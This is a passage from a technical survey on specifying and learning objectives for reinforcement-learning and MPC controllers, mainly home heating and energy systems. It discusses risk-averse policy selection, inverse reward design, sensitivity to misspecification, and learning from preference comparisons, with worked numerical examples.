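where λ lies between zero and one. At λ = 1 the method ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst outcomes. In the earlier example, with CVaR covering the worst 40 per cent of homes, BROIL picks B for λ below 0.28, C up to 0.83, and A above that.

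When the possible returns form a list, as they usually do after sampling, the following formula gives CVaR for the worst share q:

CVaR = the highest value, over all σ, of σ − (average shortfall below σ)/q

For policy C and the worst half of homes, the best σ is 9. User 2's return is 8 below that in 40 per cent of homes, so the average shortfall is 3.2 and CVaR is 9 − 3.2/0.5, or 2.6. Because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, the whole problem is a linear programme. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states on a laptop in a few hundred seconds.

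They tested it on a factory machine that deteriorates through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive, while neglecting them usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduced the worst losses while raising the average cost only slightly.

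Which policy counts as cautious depends on what the method compares returns with. In a second test, a demonstrator crossed white squares and avoided red ones, leaving the cost of red squares unclear. When Brown and colleagues maximised CVaR of the return itself, the policy took a short cut through a red square, because the route around it was longer and white squares might be costly too. When they measured each return relative to the demonstrator's, the policy avoided red squares altogether.

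A linear programme needs a model of the system. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the method to neural networks that learn by trial and error. At each update, the program runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward, and identifies the rewards under which the policy does worst. Each reward's influence on the update is then proportional to

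its probability × (λ + (1 − λ)/q if it is among the worst, or λ if it isn't)

The extra scoring takes computing time but no additional experience in the simulator.

In one test, a simulated vehicle could take a shortcut across ground that was slightly beneficial on average but had a 5 per cent chance of being disastrous. Policies trained with high λ took the shortcut, and those trained with low λ went round. Both the average and the CVaR were worse with λ set to zero than with λ set to 0.2, apparently because focusing entirely on rare outcomes made training unstable.

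Caution also helped when the average reward was misleading. A robot had to learn from three comparisons between demonstrations to collect rubbish without leaving a white area. The average of the plausible reward functions gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish, and a policy trained on it collected 1.6 pieces per run. The risk-averse policy collected 8.4, because many of the plausible reward functions penalised being in the white area, so it couldn't safely earn reward just by staying there. The 8.4 figure is for the best value of λ, which a designer wouldn't know in advance.

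A simpler form of caution subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the expected reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in a small grid. Using the average reward, the planner valued a route through an unfamiliar square at 8.0 and a detour around it at 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations reduced the value of the route through the square to 2.7, and the planner took the detour.

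### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

BROIL needs probabilities for the possible objectives, and a designer may have only the reward they wrote to estimate them from. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating that reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Designers check how a reward works in particular training conditions, so it is good evidence of what they want in those conditions but weak evidence of what they want in others.

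Let w be the true weights, and let φ be the average totals of each reward term when a policy trained on the designer's reward runs in the training environment. The true value of that behaviour is w·φ, the sum of each weight times its total. The method assumes that

probability of writing this reward, given w ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

so designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives

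probability of w, given this reward ∝ prior probability of w × exp(β × w·φ)/Z(w)

Z(w) is the total of the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written.

Suppose the designer could write either of two rewards, X and Y, and had one of two aims. Under the first aim, the behaviour from X is worth 3 and the behaviour from Y is worth 1. Under the second, both are worth 2. With β = 1, a designer with the first aim writes X 88 per cent of the time, and a designer with the second writes it half the time. If both aims seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing X raises the probability of the first to 64 per cent.

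If something never occurs in training, its total is zero whatever reward the designer writes. Its weight then cancels out of the formula, so the designer's reward provides no evidence about that weight. For example, a heat pump reward tested only in dry winter weather would not show how much the designer minds humid rooms in summer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a robot in a grid world. The training maps contained grass, dirt and a target, and the designer wrote a reward for those. The test maps were 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the reward literally drove through lava if it was on the shortest route. A second robot sampled possible values for the true reward weights and planned for the worst of them. Since some samples penalised lava heavily, this robot went around it.

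The robot also avoided most lava when it saw only 50 raw measurements of each square and the reward had no separate term for lava. The task was harder when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

Planning for the worst case required a reference point. Without one, the robot's behaviour could depend on which outcome the designer happened to score as zero, just as adding 10 to user 2's returns changed the worst-case choice. The researchers tried comparing each reward with its value in the starting state, in typical training behaviour, or across all possible routes. The robot was also safer when it assumed the worst weights separately at each step rather than one set for the whole route, probably because a small sample rarely contains a single set that is pessimistic about everything.

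The method avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so the robot would go around a pot of gold. It can't find the right objective unless the list of possible rewards contains a good approximation to it. It also assumes that designers make random mistakes, whereas real ones may make the same mistake repeatedly. The experiments had no human designers, and calculating the probabilities requires solving many planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) takes up this approach.

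For a household, the larger problem is that the method infers what the designer wanted rather than what the resident wants. It could help the utility that accidentally moved its evening peak, but not the resident who comes home to a cool living room.

### Tests in traffic, epidemic, glucose and energy control

The most relevant recent test uses the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the user's objective could be any reward with a given correlation r to the designer's under the base policy. They train for the worst reward in that set, which also keeps the new policy close to the base policy. In the notation used earlier for the occupancy penalty, the user's guaranteed gain is

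r × G_d − √((1 − r²) × (χ² − G_d²))

With r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a gain of 0.4 on the designer's reward, this formula guarantees the user a gain of 0.14, slightly more than the 0.125 from the earlier formula.

Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier occupancy penalty, as expected of policies trained on worst-case return. A more informative test scored each traffic and epidemic policy on 1,000 randomly chosen sets of weights. The new method had the highest average score and the smallest spread over a wide range of correlations. Some of its improvement over the earlier method probably came from better training of the network that compares the new policy with the base policy, because the earlier method also improved when given the same extra training.

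A second version assumes that the user's objective is a weighted sum of known terms, which rules out many implausible worst cases. It lost much of its advantage when the true objective included a term missing from the list, such as commute time, while the general version was barely affected. The second version can therefore help a designer who knows the terms but is unsure of their weights, but the general version is safer when the designer may have forgotten a term.

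There is little evidence from energy control. In the early 2010s, researchers computed minimax strategies for energy and comfort in office buildings, but no recent study seems to compare the four rules on a learned controller for a heat pump or battery. The 2026 work mostly uses small artificial problems or the simulators above.

The published microgrid results allow a rough comparison of three rules for choosing a policy, using the same three carbon weights and illustrative users as before. Minimax regret gives the middle weight, 0.25, and so does maximizing the average total if the users are equally likely. The worst-case rule gives 0.125, the best of the three weights for the user who cares only about money. That user always has the lowest total, because the other two add the value of the carbon saved to the same financial savings. The two users who care about carbon therefore don't affect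 the worst-case choice, even though one of them loses $3,440 a year as a result.

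## Learning what the user wants

A designer who doesn't know the user's objective can install a cautious policy or collect evidence about what the user wants. The evidence can come from observing what users do or from asking them which of two outcomes they prefer. Either way, the designer has to assume something about how users' objectives affect their actions or answers, and a wrong assumption can lead the designer to infer the wrong objective.

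### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary RL starts with a reward and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This requires a behavioural model, a rule that predicts how somebody with a given reward would act. The simplest model assumes that people always take the best action. Another common one, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they take better actions more often:

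probability of an action ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the return from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how consistent the person is. A third model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for randomness, much as SAC does.

Suppose a resident who comes home to a cool room turns the heating on 73 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, β times the difference in Q between heating and not heating is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. The resident's lapses are useful because their frequency indicates how much better heating is than not heating. If the resident always turned the heating on and we assumed perfect choice, we could infer only that heating was at least as good as not heating.

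### A washing machine and three scripted users

In *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) describe what they believe is the first attempt to infer user preferences in energy management. In their study, a washing machine has to run for two hours a day. Running it before seven in the morning earns comfort points because the clothes are ready when the household gets up, but running it around midday is cheaper because the home then has its own renewable power.

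The method has four steps:

1. Train a preference-conditioned policy for cost and comfort.
2. Run it at many different weights and record the total cost and comfort each time.
3. Train a second network to predict the weights from those totals.
4. Give the second network the totals from a household's own behaviour.

Older methods train a new policy for every guess at the weights, which takes much longer. The electricity prices and background loads were real data, but three fixed schedules represented the users.

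| Scripted user | Washing times | Inferred weight on cost | Inferred weight on comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 2–4 am | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Low cost | 10–11 am and 2–3 pm | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Mixture | 6–7 am and 10–11 am | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The inferred weights are in the right order, but they can't be checked against true weights because a schedule has none. The comfort schedule ignores cost, yet its inferred weight on cost is 0.26. This may be because any comfort weight above some threshold leads to washing at night, so the behaviour fits a range of weights equally well. A network trained to minimise squared error would then predict something near the middle of that range.

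Lu and colleagues also trained a new policy on each set of inferred weights and ran it for about a week. For the mixture, this policy had lower costs than the schedule and scored 14 comfort points to the schedule's 12. This is weak evidence that the inferred weights were right, because a policy that does better on both cost and comfort would suit any user better, however they weighed the two.

The Ontario estimate of the value of a degree-hour came from real households, but it also relied on a behavioural model in which people who object will override the controller.

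### How a nearly correct behavioural model can fail

No simple model describes people exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models of human behavior are wrong in most applications. For example, most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, and psychologists have plenty of evidence against both assumptions.

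Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model of the user can still lead to a reward that is far from correct. They measure the error in the reward with a STARC distance, which is zero when two rewards rank all policies identically and one when the rankings are opposite.

If the designer has the wrong β but everything else is right, the inferred differences in value are all off by the same factor, so the ranking of policies is still correct.

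A mistake in the discount factor can be much worse. In the two-state house described earlier, heating costs one point and ending a step cold costs three, so the user wants the heating on. Suppose the designer assumes γ = 0.90. Shaping the reward with a potential of 1,000 for warm and zero for cold wouldn't change behaviour at that discount factor, so IRL can't distinguish the shaped reward from the original using the data and may return either. If the user's discount factor is really 0.91, the shaping no longer cancels out and leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 points, for every step that ends warm. Heating now effectively costs 11 points and staying cold costs three, so the best policy at γ = 0.91 never heats.

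A smaller error in γ is just as harmful if the potential is larger. Skalse and Abate prove that no error is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, a value they describe as very large.

A designer could exclude such strange rewards by allowing only energy and discomfort, with one unknown weight between them. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true one remains among them. The remaining error can be large. If a resident is just willing to spend 1 kWh on preheating to avoid one degree-hour of discomfort a day later, a designer who assumes γ = 0.99 per quarter-hour would infer that a degree-hour is worth 2.6 kWh. The inferred value would be 1.6 kWh with γ = 0.995 and 7.0 kWh with γ = 0.98.

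The same theorem holds for mistakes about how the system responds to actions. A resident who believes that floor heating warms the house in half an hour turns it on at half past six and expects a warm kitchen at seven. An algorithm that models the floor accurately and assumes the resident does too would conclude that the resident doesn't mind a cold kitchen.

Small errors in the record of behaviour can also matter, because opposite preferences can lead to almost the same behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model, a resident who turns the heating on 51 per cent of the time and one who does so 49 per cent of the time have opposite preferences, but an estimate from 100 observations has a standard error of five percentage points, which is too large to distinguish them reliably. Confusing the two does little harm if both are close to indifferent, but it could do serious harm if they care a great deal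 and rarely pay attention to the thermostat.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that the typical error is large. In a longer article, Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experiment by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models produced large errors that shrank as the models improved. Improving the model is hard, however, and learning it from the same data as the reward doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that several bad explanations always fit that data too. For example, someone who forgets to turn the heating off behaves just like someone who wants to heat an empty house.

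Skalse and Abate also cite work by Cao and colleagues in which combining behaviour from several environments narrowed the range of possible rewards. For a household, changes in the electricity tariff might help in the same way, since they show how much comfort people give up at different prices.

### Asking for comparisons

Asking people to compare outcomes avoids the need to explain how they chose their actions. The usual model for the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring outcome A to outcome B is

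1 / (1 + exp(−(return of A − return of B)))

Equal returns give a probability of 50 per cent, and an advantage of one point gives 73 per cent.

Suppose a resident compares two winter days. The cool day uses 20 kWh and causes 6 degree-hours of discomfort, while the warm day uses 26 kWh and causes 1. Let v be the most kilowatt-hours the resident would use to avoid one degree-hour. The warm day uses 6 kWh more and avoids 5 degree-hours, so its advantage is 5v − 6.

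| Value of a degree-hour (v) | Advantage of the warm day | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kWh | −1.0 | 27% |
| 1.2 kWh | 0 | 50% |
| 1.4 kWh | 1.0 | 73% |
| 2.0 kWh | 4.0 | 98% |

If the resident sees ten such pairs and picks the warm day seven times, the best-fitting advantage is the logarithm of 7/3, or 0.85. That makes v about 1.37 kWh, equivalent to w = 0.34 in the Brussels heat pump study. If the resident picked the warm day all ten times, the best-fitting v would be infinite, and the designer would learn little except that v is above 1.2. The most useful questions are therefore those where the choice is close.

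The estimate also depends on how decisive the resident is. If the resident needed an advantage of 2 kWh, not 1, to choose the better option 73 per cent of the time, the same seven answers would imply a v of 1.54. Questions with different trade-offs would let the designer estimate decisiveness as well.

### An MPC objective from pairs of trajectories

Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, used this model to write a controller's objective. Their simulated system has three masses joined by springs, and the controller pushes the outer two to bring everything to rest. They generated 50 trajectories with randomly tuned controllers and compared them in pairs. No human took part in the comparisons. The preferred trajectory in each pair was the one with the lower score on a formula with fixed weights on position, speed and force.

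The table shows how well the fitted objectives predicted the answers to 500 further comparisons and how much higher the cost was than with the true weights.

| Comparisons used for fitting | Correct predictions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 35.5% |
| 60 | 94.8% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 23.0% |
| 400 | 99.4% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.3% |

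Random weights already predicted more than four-fifths of the answers, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good controller. Krupa and colleagues conclude that a few hundred comparisons are enough. That slightly understates the effort, because they used the other 500 comparisons to choose the best of 20 fits for each objective.

The learned weights were often very different from the true ones, even when the controller behaved almost as it would with the true weights. Such weights may therefore work well in the system where the designer learned them but badly if that system changes.

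In a second test, the formula ranked trajectories by how soon they settled and broke ties in favor of the smaller peak force. No objective of the kind being fitted could represent that ranking exactly. After 20 comparisons, the controller typically took 16 steps to settle, compared with 10 for randomly weighted controllers. After 1,000 comparisons, it took eight.

### One question a day in a heated building

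*Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* describes a method that asks the occupant once a day, over two simulated months, whether today was better than yesterday. It uses the answers to adjust two settings of an MPC controller: the minimum daytime temperature and the electricity price above which that minimum drops to 20 °C.

After each answer, the algorithm keeps every utility function that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the settings that offer the largest improvement on the previous day under any of these functions. This makes it try settings it knows little about, and the occupant has to live with the results. One day, for example, it tried a higher minimum temperature, which raised the energy bill.

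The algorithm also accounts for the day's average outdoor temperature. Otherwise, it might attribute an improvement to its settings when milder weather caused it.

The study simulated its two occupants with formulas. With the formula that counted only energy costs, the method cut those costs by up to 18.6 per cent compared with the standard controller. A version without weather data did equally well, because the cheapest settings were the same every day. With the formula that emphasised comfort, the method improved the score by up to 23 per cent, but the version without weather data did worse than the standard controller in several of its eight runs.

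The comfort result depends heavily on the team's formula. It assumes that the ideal indoor temperature is 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, so the ideal rises by a full degree for every degree it warms outside. Missing this target by one degree adds a 100-point penalty, as much as the formula's other term would add if everybody in the building were dissatisfied. An algorithm that tracks the weather was bound to do well with an occupant who adapts this much to the outdoor temperature, but real people probably adapt less.

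### Questions about what earlier teaching missed

With so few answers available, a controller should ask about what it hasn't yet learned. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. People first demonstrate the task, but they can't attend to every feature of it at once, so they teach some features poorly. The method keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare the pair of movements that should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about.

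In simulations, where formulas answered the questions, discarding the bad estimates improved performance after five questions by an average of 13 per cent over a standard method.

Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people, the only human participants in any of these experiments. Each answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions: with the better starting estimates, with the explanations, with both, and with neither. Both features significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than separately. Explanations also reduced the participants' workload.

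However, the researchers gave the participants four goals, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, instead of asking for their own preferences. They showed the participants examples of good movements and scored the learned reward against the researchers' formula. They also gave the method a correct list of the poorly taught features. The study shows that people can pass on an objective through comparisons, but it can't show whether they would be satisfied with a controller trained on their own answers.

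The explanations also left one participant unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the rest. Similarly, a heat pump controller that asked residents to think only about noise would learn that they prefer quiet nights, but not how much warmth they would give up for them.

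### Repairing the designer's reward

The methods so far learn most of the objective from the user. Designers usually know a good deal about it already, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to preserve that knowledge. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the designer's reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
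2. Run this policy and a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and pair each run of one with each run of the other.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a neural network that adjusts the reward for each transition so that the total predicts the answers.
5. Repeat from step 1.

Step 4 includes two penalties. The first discourages any correction to the value of either run when the designer's reward already ranked the pair correctly. The second discourages raising the value of the preferred run when the reward ranked the pair wrongly, so most of the correction lowers the value of the rejected run.

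In the earlier example of the blocked slip road, the designer's reward was 19 for blocking the road and 18 for merging. A user who sees both will prefer merging. PBRR would then lower the reward for blocking to below 18, instead of raising the reward for merging above 19. The next policy stops blocking the road and pursues the remaining option that scores highest under the designer's reward.

Raising the value of the preferred run can leave the policy stuck. In the tomato garden, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes. Without the two penalties, the corrected reward overvalued those three, so the new policy went to them and ignored the others.

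Comparing the current policy with a reference also helps to find the errors that matter, because training leads the policy towards whatever the reward overvalues, and the comparison shows this to the user. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a case in which one such comparison is enough to find the best option, while random comparisons would take, on average, half as many questions as there are options. They also construct a case in which the method gets stuck. Once the policy beats the reference, every answer may be consistent with the designer's reward, so nothing prompts a further correction even if a better option exists. They prove that, under idealised assumptions including error-free answers, a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference.

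The experiments used the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators and the tomato garden. A formula again stood in for the user, with random errors following the Bradley–Terry model. The main alternatives were learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction without the penalties or the reference comparisons, and keeping the policy close to the reference.

| Environment | Comparisons per round | Result after two rounds | Further finding |
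|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 361 | Equal to learning from scratch | One round repaired a different reward that ignored speed |
| Epidemic | 6,241 | Better than every alternative | Longer training on the repaired reward improved the policy |
| Glucose | 1,521 | Better than every alternative | Much longer training made the policy worse |
| Tomato garden | 361 | Better than every alternative | Repair failed when the initial reward was random |

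In all four environments, the final policies outperformed the reference policy, and no alternative did better within the number of comparisons tested. The method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, which is an advantage over penalties that keep a controller close to existing behaviour. But the glucose result shows that a repaired reward can still contain errors that stronger optimisation will expose.

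Learning from scratch often produced unstable results. In the garden, after 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward function gave reward for standing by a tomato, so the robot stayed next to one instead of watering all the tomatoes.

PBRR needs fewer answers than competing methods, but still far more than a household could give. A single round of 361 comparisons would take almost a year at one a day, the rate in the building study. Two rounds in the epidemic simulator require 12,482 comparisons between 192-day histories, which would take more than 200 hours at one a minute. Real users might also make more errors than simulated ones. In the garden, performance fell when the team doubled the noise in the simulated user's answers, which lowers a 90 per cent chance of judging a pair correctly to 75 per cent.

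### Where comparisons can still mislead

Asking users to compare outcomes avoids some of the mistakes that make IRL fragile. The resident with the slow floor heating can say that they prefer a cooler kitchen after a quiet night to a warm kitchen after a noisy one, without knowing how the heating works. The designer doesn't have to assume that the resident plans well or acts consistently.

But the Bradley–Terry model is itself a model of human behaviour, and it can be wrong. Suppose one recording shows a house warming from 15 to 20 °C and another shows a house cooling from 21 to 20 °C. The second has less discomfort in total, yet many people would say the first controller did better because it started from a worse position. Knox and colleagues found that people's judgements of short clips depended more on how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible than on total reward. Hatgis-Kessell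 and colleagues cite this finding and mostly compare complete runs for that reason, although this makes it harder to tell which moment decided a person's answer.

The PBRR experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 both to generate the answers and to learn from them, so they didn't test what happens when a person weighs the end of the day more heavily than the designer expects.

People's tastes also change. The building controller could account for the effect of outdoor temperature because its designers had listed it as an input, but it had no input for a new baby, an illness or someone starting to work from home. After such a change, the old answers would keep biasing the settings towards what the household used to want. Discarding answers after a month would help, but at one question a day, that would leave only about 30 to learn from.

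If several people share a home, pooling their answers can produce an objective that none of them holds. Suppose one occupant always picks the cool day in the earlier example and another always picks the warm one. If they answer equally often, the estimated value of a degree-hour is exactly 1.2 kWh, the same as for a single resident who is indifferent between the two days. If the second occupant is at home more and gives seven of every ten answers, the estimate rises to 1.37 kWh, the same as for the single resident who chose the warm day seven times. The person who answers more often therefore has more influence over the temperature. Keeping each person's answers separate would prevent this, but the household would still need a rule for combining them.

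## Letting users set weights or limits

A household's weights are useful only if the controller can act on them. Retraining a policy for every home, and again whenever a baby arrives or someone starts working from home, would be slow and expensive. A manufacturer can avoid this by training one policy that takes weights as an input, by combining a few policies trained with different weights, or by using model predictive control (MPC). The manufacturer can also let users set a limit instead of weights, such as how long the living room may be too cold.

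### Training one policy for many weights

In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) describe how to train a preference-conditioned policy:

1. The simulator returns one reward for each term, such as energy and discomfort, instead of a single total.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws random weights that add up to one. The actor and the critic both receive them as inputs, along with the state.
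3. The critic predicts a separate return for each term. After each action, the program calculates how much better or worse than predicted the action was on each term.
4. It multiplies these differences by the episode's weights and adds them up. If the sum is positive, it makes that action more likely in that state with those weights.

Suppose leaving the heating off turns out 2 points better than predicted on energy and 3 points worse on comfort. For a user who gives energy a weight of 0.8 and comfort 0.2, the weighted sum is +1, so the network learns to leave the heating off. For a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the sum is −1.5, so it learns to turn the heating on.

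If the networks don't receive the weights, the same procedure produces a single policy tuned to the average of the weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues used such a policy for comparison, along with an ordinary one trained on a single reward. In three video games, the ordinary policy tended to reach better outcomes than the policy conditioned on the weights, but the conditioned policy offered a wider range of outcomes.

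### Combining policies from a library

With Barreto and colleagues' successor features, the separate predictions of each term's total described earlier, a controller can use policies trained for old weights to handle new ones.

Suppose a manufacturer has trained one heating policy to save money and another to provide more warmth. At five o'clock, the controller predicts the total costs of each possible action, assuming that one of the two policies takes over afterwards.

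| Action now, then policy | Energy | Discomfort | Cost at w = 0.1 | Cost at w = 0.3 | Cost at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, then thrifty | 10 | 40 | 14.0 | 22.0 | 50 |
| Heat, then thrifty | 14 | 25 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 39 |
| Off, then warm | 22 | 12 | 23.2 | 25.6 | 34 |
| Heat, then warm | 24 | 8 | 24.8 | 26.4 | 32 |

Generalised policy improvement takes the action from the row with the lowest cost, then repeats the calculation at the next step. For a user with w = 0.3, it turns the heating on now, although the thrifty policy alone would leave it off and the warm policy alone would have a higher cost. If the predictions are accurate, the combined controller does at least as well for every user as the best single policy in the library.

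Barreto and colleagues' bound on the user's loss is

loss ≤ 2 × (largest feature size × distance to the nearest trained weights + prediction error) / (1 − γ)

Feature size here means the size of the reward terms in one step. The first part is the earlier upper bound on regret, applied to the nearest trained policy.

The bound can require far more policies than users need. If discomfort in the Brussels house never exceeds 10 degrees, a manufacturer would need more than 600 policies to guarantee that no user with a weight between 0.02 and 2 loses more than a tenth of a warm house's average energy use. But the published results suggest that a few would be enough. For example, a user with w = 0.375 incurs about 106 penalty points whether the designer sets MPC's weight to 0.375 or to 2.

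Some newer methods find the weights at which two policies in the library tie, then train next at whichever of those weights leave the most room for improvement. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Sustainable Home Energy Management*, applied this to household appliances, using London weather data. Besides accepting any weights, the controller had to adapt to weather that changed how much renewable power the home had. A policy trained on one month of data couldn't beat a simple rule, and further training on new data didn't help much.

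Lu and colleagues therefore trained a starting network that could adapt quickly and a second network that detected when generation patterns had changed. Compared with the strongest alternative, their best version lowered bills by 3.3 per cent, raised comfort by 2.7 per cent and used 97 per cent less training data.

### Entering new weights in MPC

An MPC controller doesn't need a library of policies for different weights. In the Brussels study, Liebeskind and colleagues fitted one model of the house in about 16 seconds and used it at every weight. With the learned controller, each new weight needed another policy, which took about ten minutes to train on a data-centre graphics processor.

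Once trained, the learned policy needs 22 microseconds per step, compared with four seconds for MPC. Four seconds is fast enough when the controller acts every 15 minutes, but Liebeskind and colleagues measured it on a server processor. A cheap thermostat chip would take longer, and MPC's worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the planning horizon. A preference-conditioned policy needs only a few extra inputs, so it should run about as fast as an ordinary learned policy.

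A planner's predictive model can also be tuned to the old weights. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) studies simple medical models that clinicians can inspect. Such a model can't predict everything well, so engineers may tune it to support good decisions under one reward. If that reward penalises low blood pressure, for instance, the model will predict blood pressure more accurately at the expense of other variables, and plans based on it may be poor for a patient with different priorities.

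Several models often lead to equally good decisions under the original reward. Sharma and colleagues choose the one whose plans do best on average over a range of other weights. They ask experts only for the range, because experts can usually say which trade-offs are reasonable but not how common each one is. A heating engineer who tunes a model at one comfort weight could use the same approach before letting residents change that weight.

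### Tests on batteries, buildings and robots

There is little evidence yet from energy systems. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a preference-conditioned policy to run a simulated energy store. One reward term penalises the cost of buying electricity, and the other subtracts a point whenever the store discharges, as a rough measure of wear. The policy was trained on learned estimates of these rewards instead of the rewards themselves. A scripted teacher compared pairs of ten-step recordings under stated weights, and a network learned a reward for each term from the comparisons.

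The policy trained on preferences had a higher average score across random weights than one trained directly on the true rewards. Mu and colleagues suggest that preferences guided learning more flexibly. But the teacher calculated its answers from the true rewards, so it had no extra information about the objective. The gain must have come from easier training or, with only five runs, from chance.

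The method removes the need to write a formula for each term, but it still requires weights. The teacher has to judge each pair as someone with weights of, say, 0.3 and 0.7 would. A program can do that exactly, while a person would have to imagine having somebody else's priorities. Each round also requires 3,000 answers, one for each of 300 pairs at each of ten sets of weights.

Residents may find it easier to give an instruction in a sentence than to choose a set of numbers. *Energy Vision-Language-Action* (Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called EVLA, in which a network predicts a 16-step battery schedule from measurements, an artificial image and an instruction. The instructions fall into five types: save energy, favour comfort, balance the two, support the grid, or run in an eco mode. The benchmark pairs the same household conditions with all five.

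In a pilot with 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples, the prediction error was 0.386 with the instruction and 0.863 without it. Removing the image made almost no difference. The network clearly used the instruction, but no network could do well without it, because the same conditions were paired with five different target schedules. A program produced those targets using a cost formula for each type of instruction, so the result shows that the network learned the designers' interpretation of "comfort", which a resident may not share. The pilot didn't test the schedules on a battery, even in simulation.

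*Building2Building* defines a more direct test, in which the building stays the same while the energy weight switches between 0 and 0.5 and the target temperature follows one of three patterns. Its generalisation experiments, however, keep the energy weight at zero and change the building. In 100 test houses, policies trained for each house did best. A shared policy did better with facts such as floor area and year of construction than without them, but it still failed in a few houses. Giving a policy the user's weights as inputs may likewise help without making it as good as one trained for those weights.

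The best evidence on weights missing from training comes from simulated walking and swimming robots. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed 30 per cent of the data, leaving gaps in the range of weights. They trained a policy on the remaining data, then on the best recordings in it, and tested the policy on weights in the gaps. An alignment score compared the direction of each outcome with that of a reference outcome for the same weights, where 1 means the same direction, 0.5 a right angle and 0 opposite directions.

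| Robot | Trained only on the missing weights | No training on the missing weights | After 1,000 further training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Walker2d | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The first column shows scores for a policy trained from scratch for the same 1,000 steps. Learning from nearby weights worked well for most robots but badly for the two-objective Hopper, so a designer shouldn't assume that a policy will perform well at weights between those it was trained on. The policy also accepted instructions such as "run economically", but fixed templates generated all of these instructions from the numerical weights.

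### Checking that behaviour follows the weights

A conditioned policy can score well on standard tests even if it ignores the weights or responds to them wrongly. Suppose a controller offers three outcomes, worth (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) points for savings and comfort. The usual score, hypervolume, is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point to each outcome. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the hypervolume is 11.

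If someone wires the slider backwards, so that asking for comfort produces savings, the controller still offers the same three outcomes and the hypervolume is still 11. A controller that ignores the slider and always delivers (3.5, 3.5) scores 12.25, which is higher. It may suit a typical user, but someone who cares only about savings gets 3.5 instead of 4 and has no way to change that.

Another standard score, expected utility, averages the weighted return over many possible users. One version uses the best outcome for each user, judged by that user's weights, that the controller can produce at any setting. This also misses the reversed slider, because it counts that outcome even if the user's own setting produces a different one. Mu and colleagues score what the policy does when it receives the user's own weights, which would reveal the reversal. But a policy that ignores the weights can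 still get a high average.

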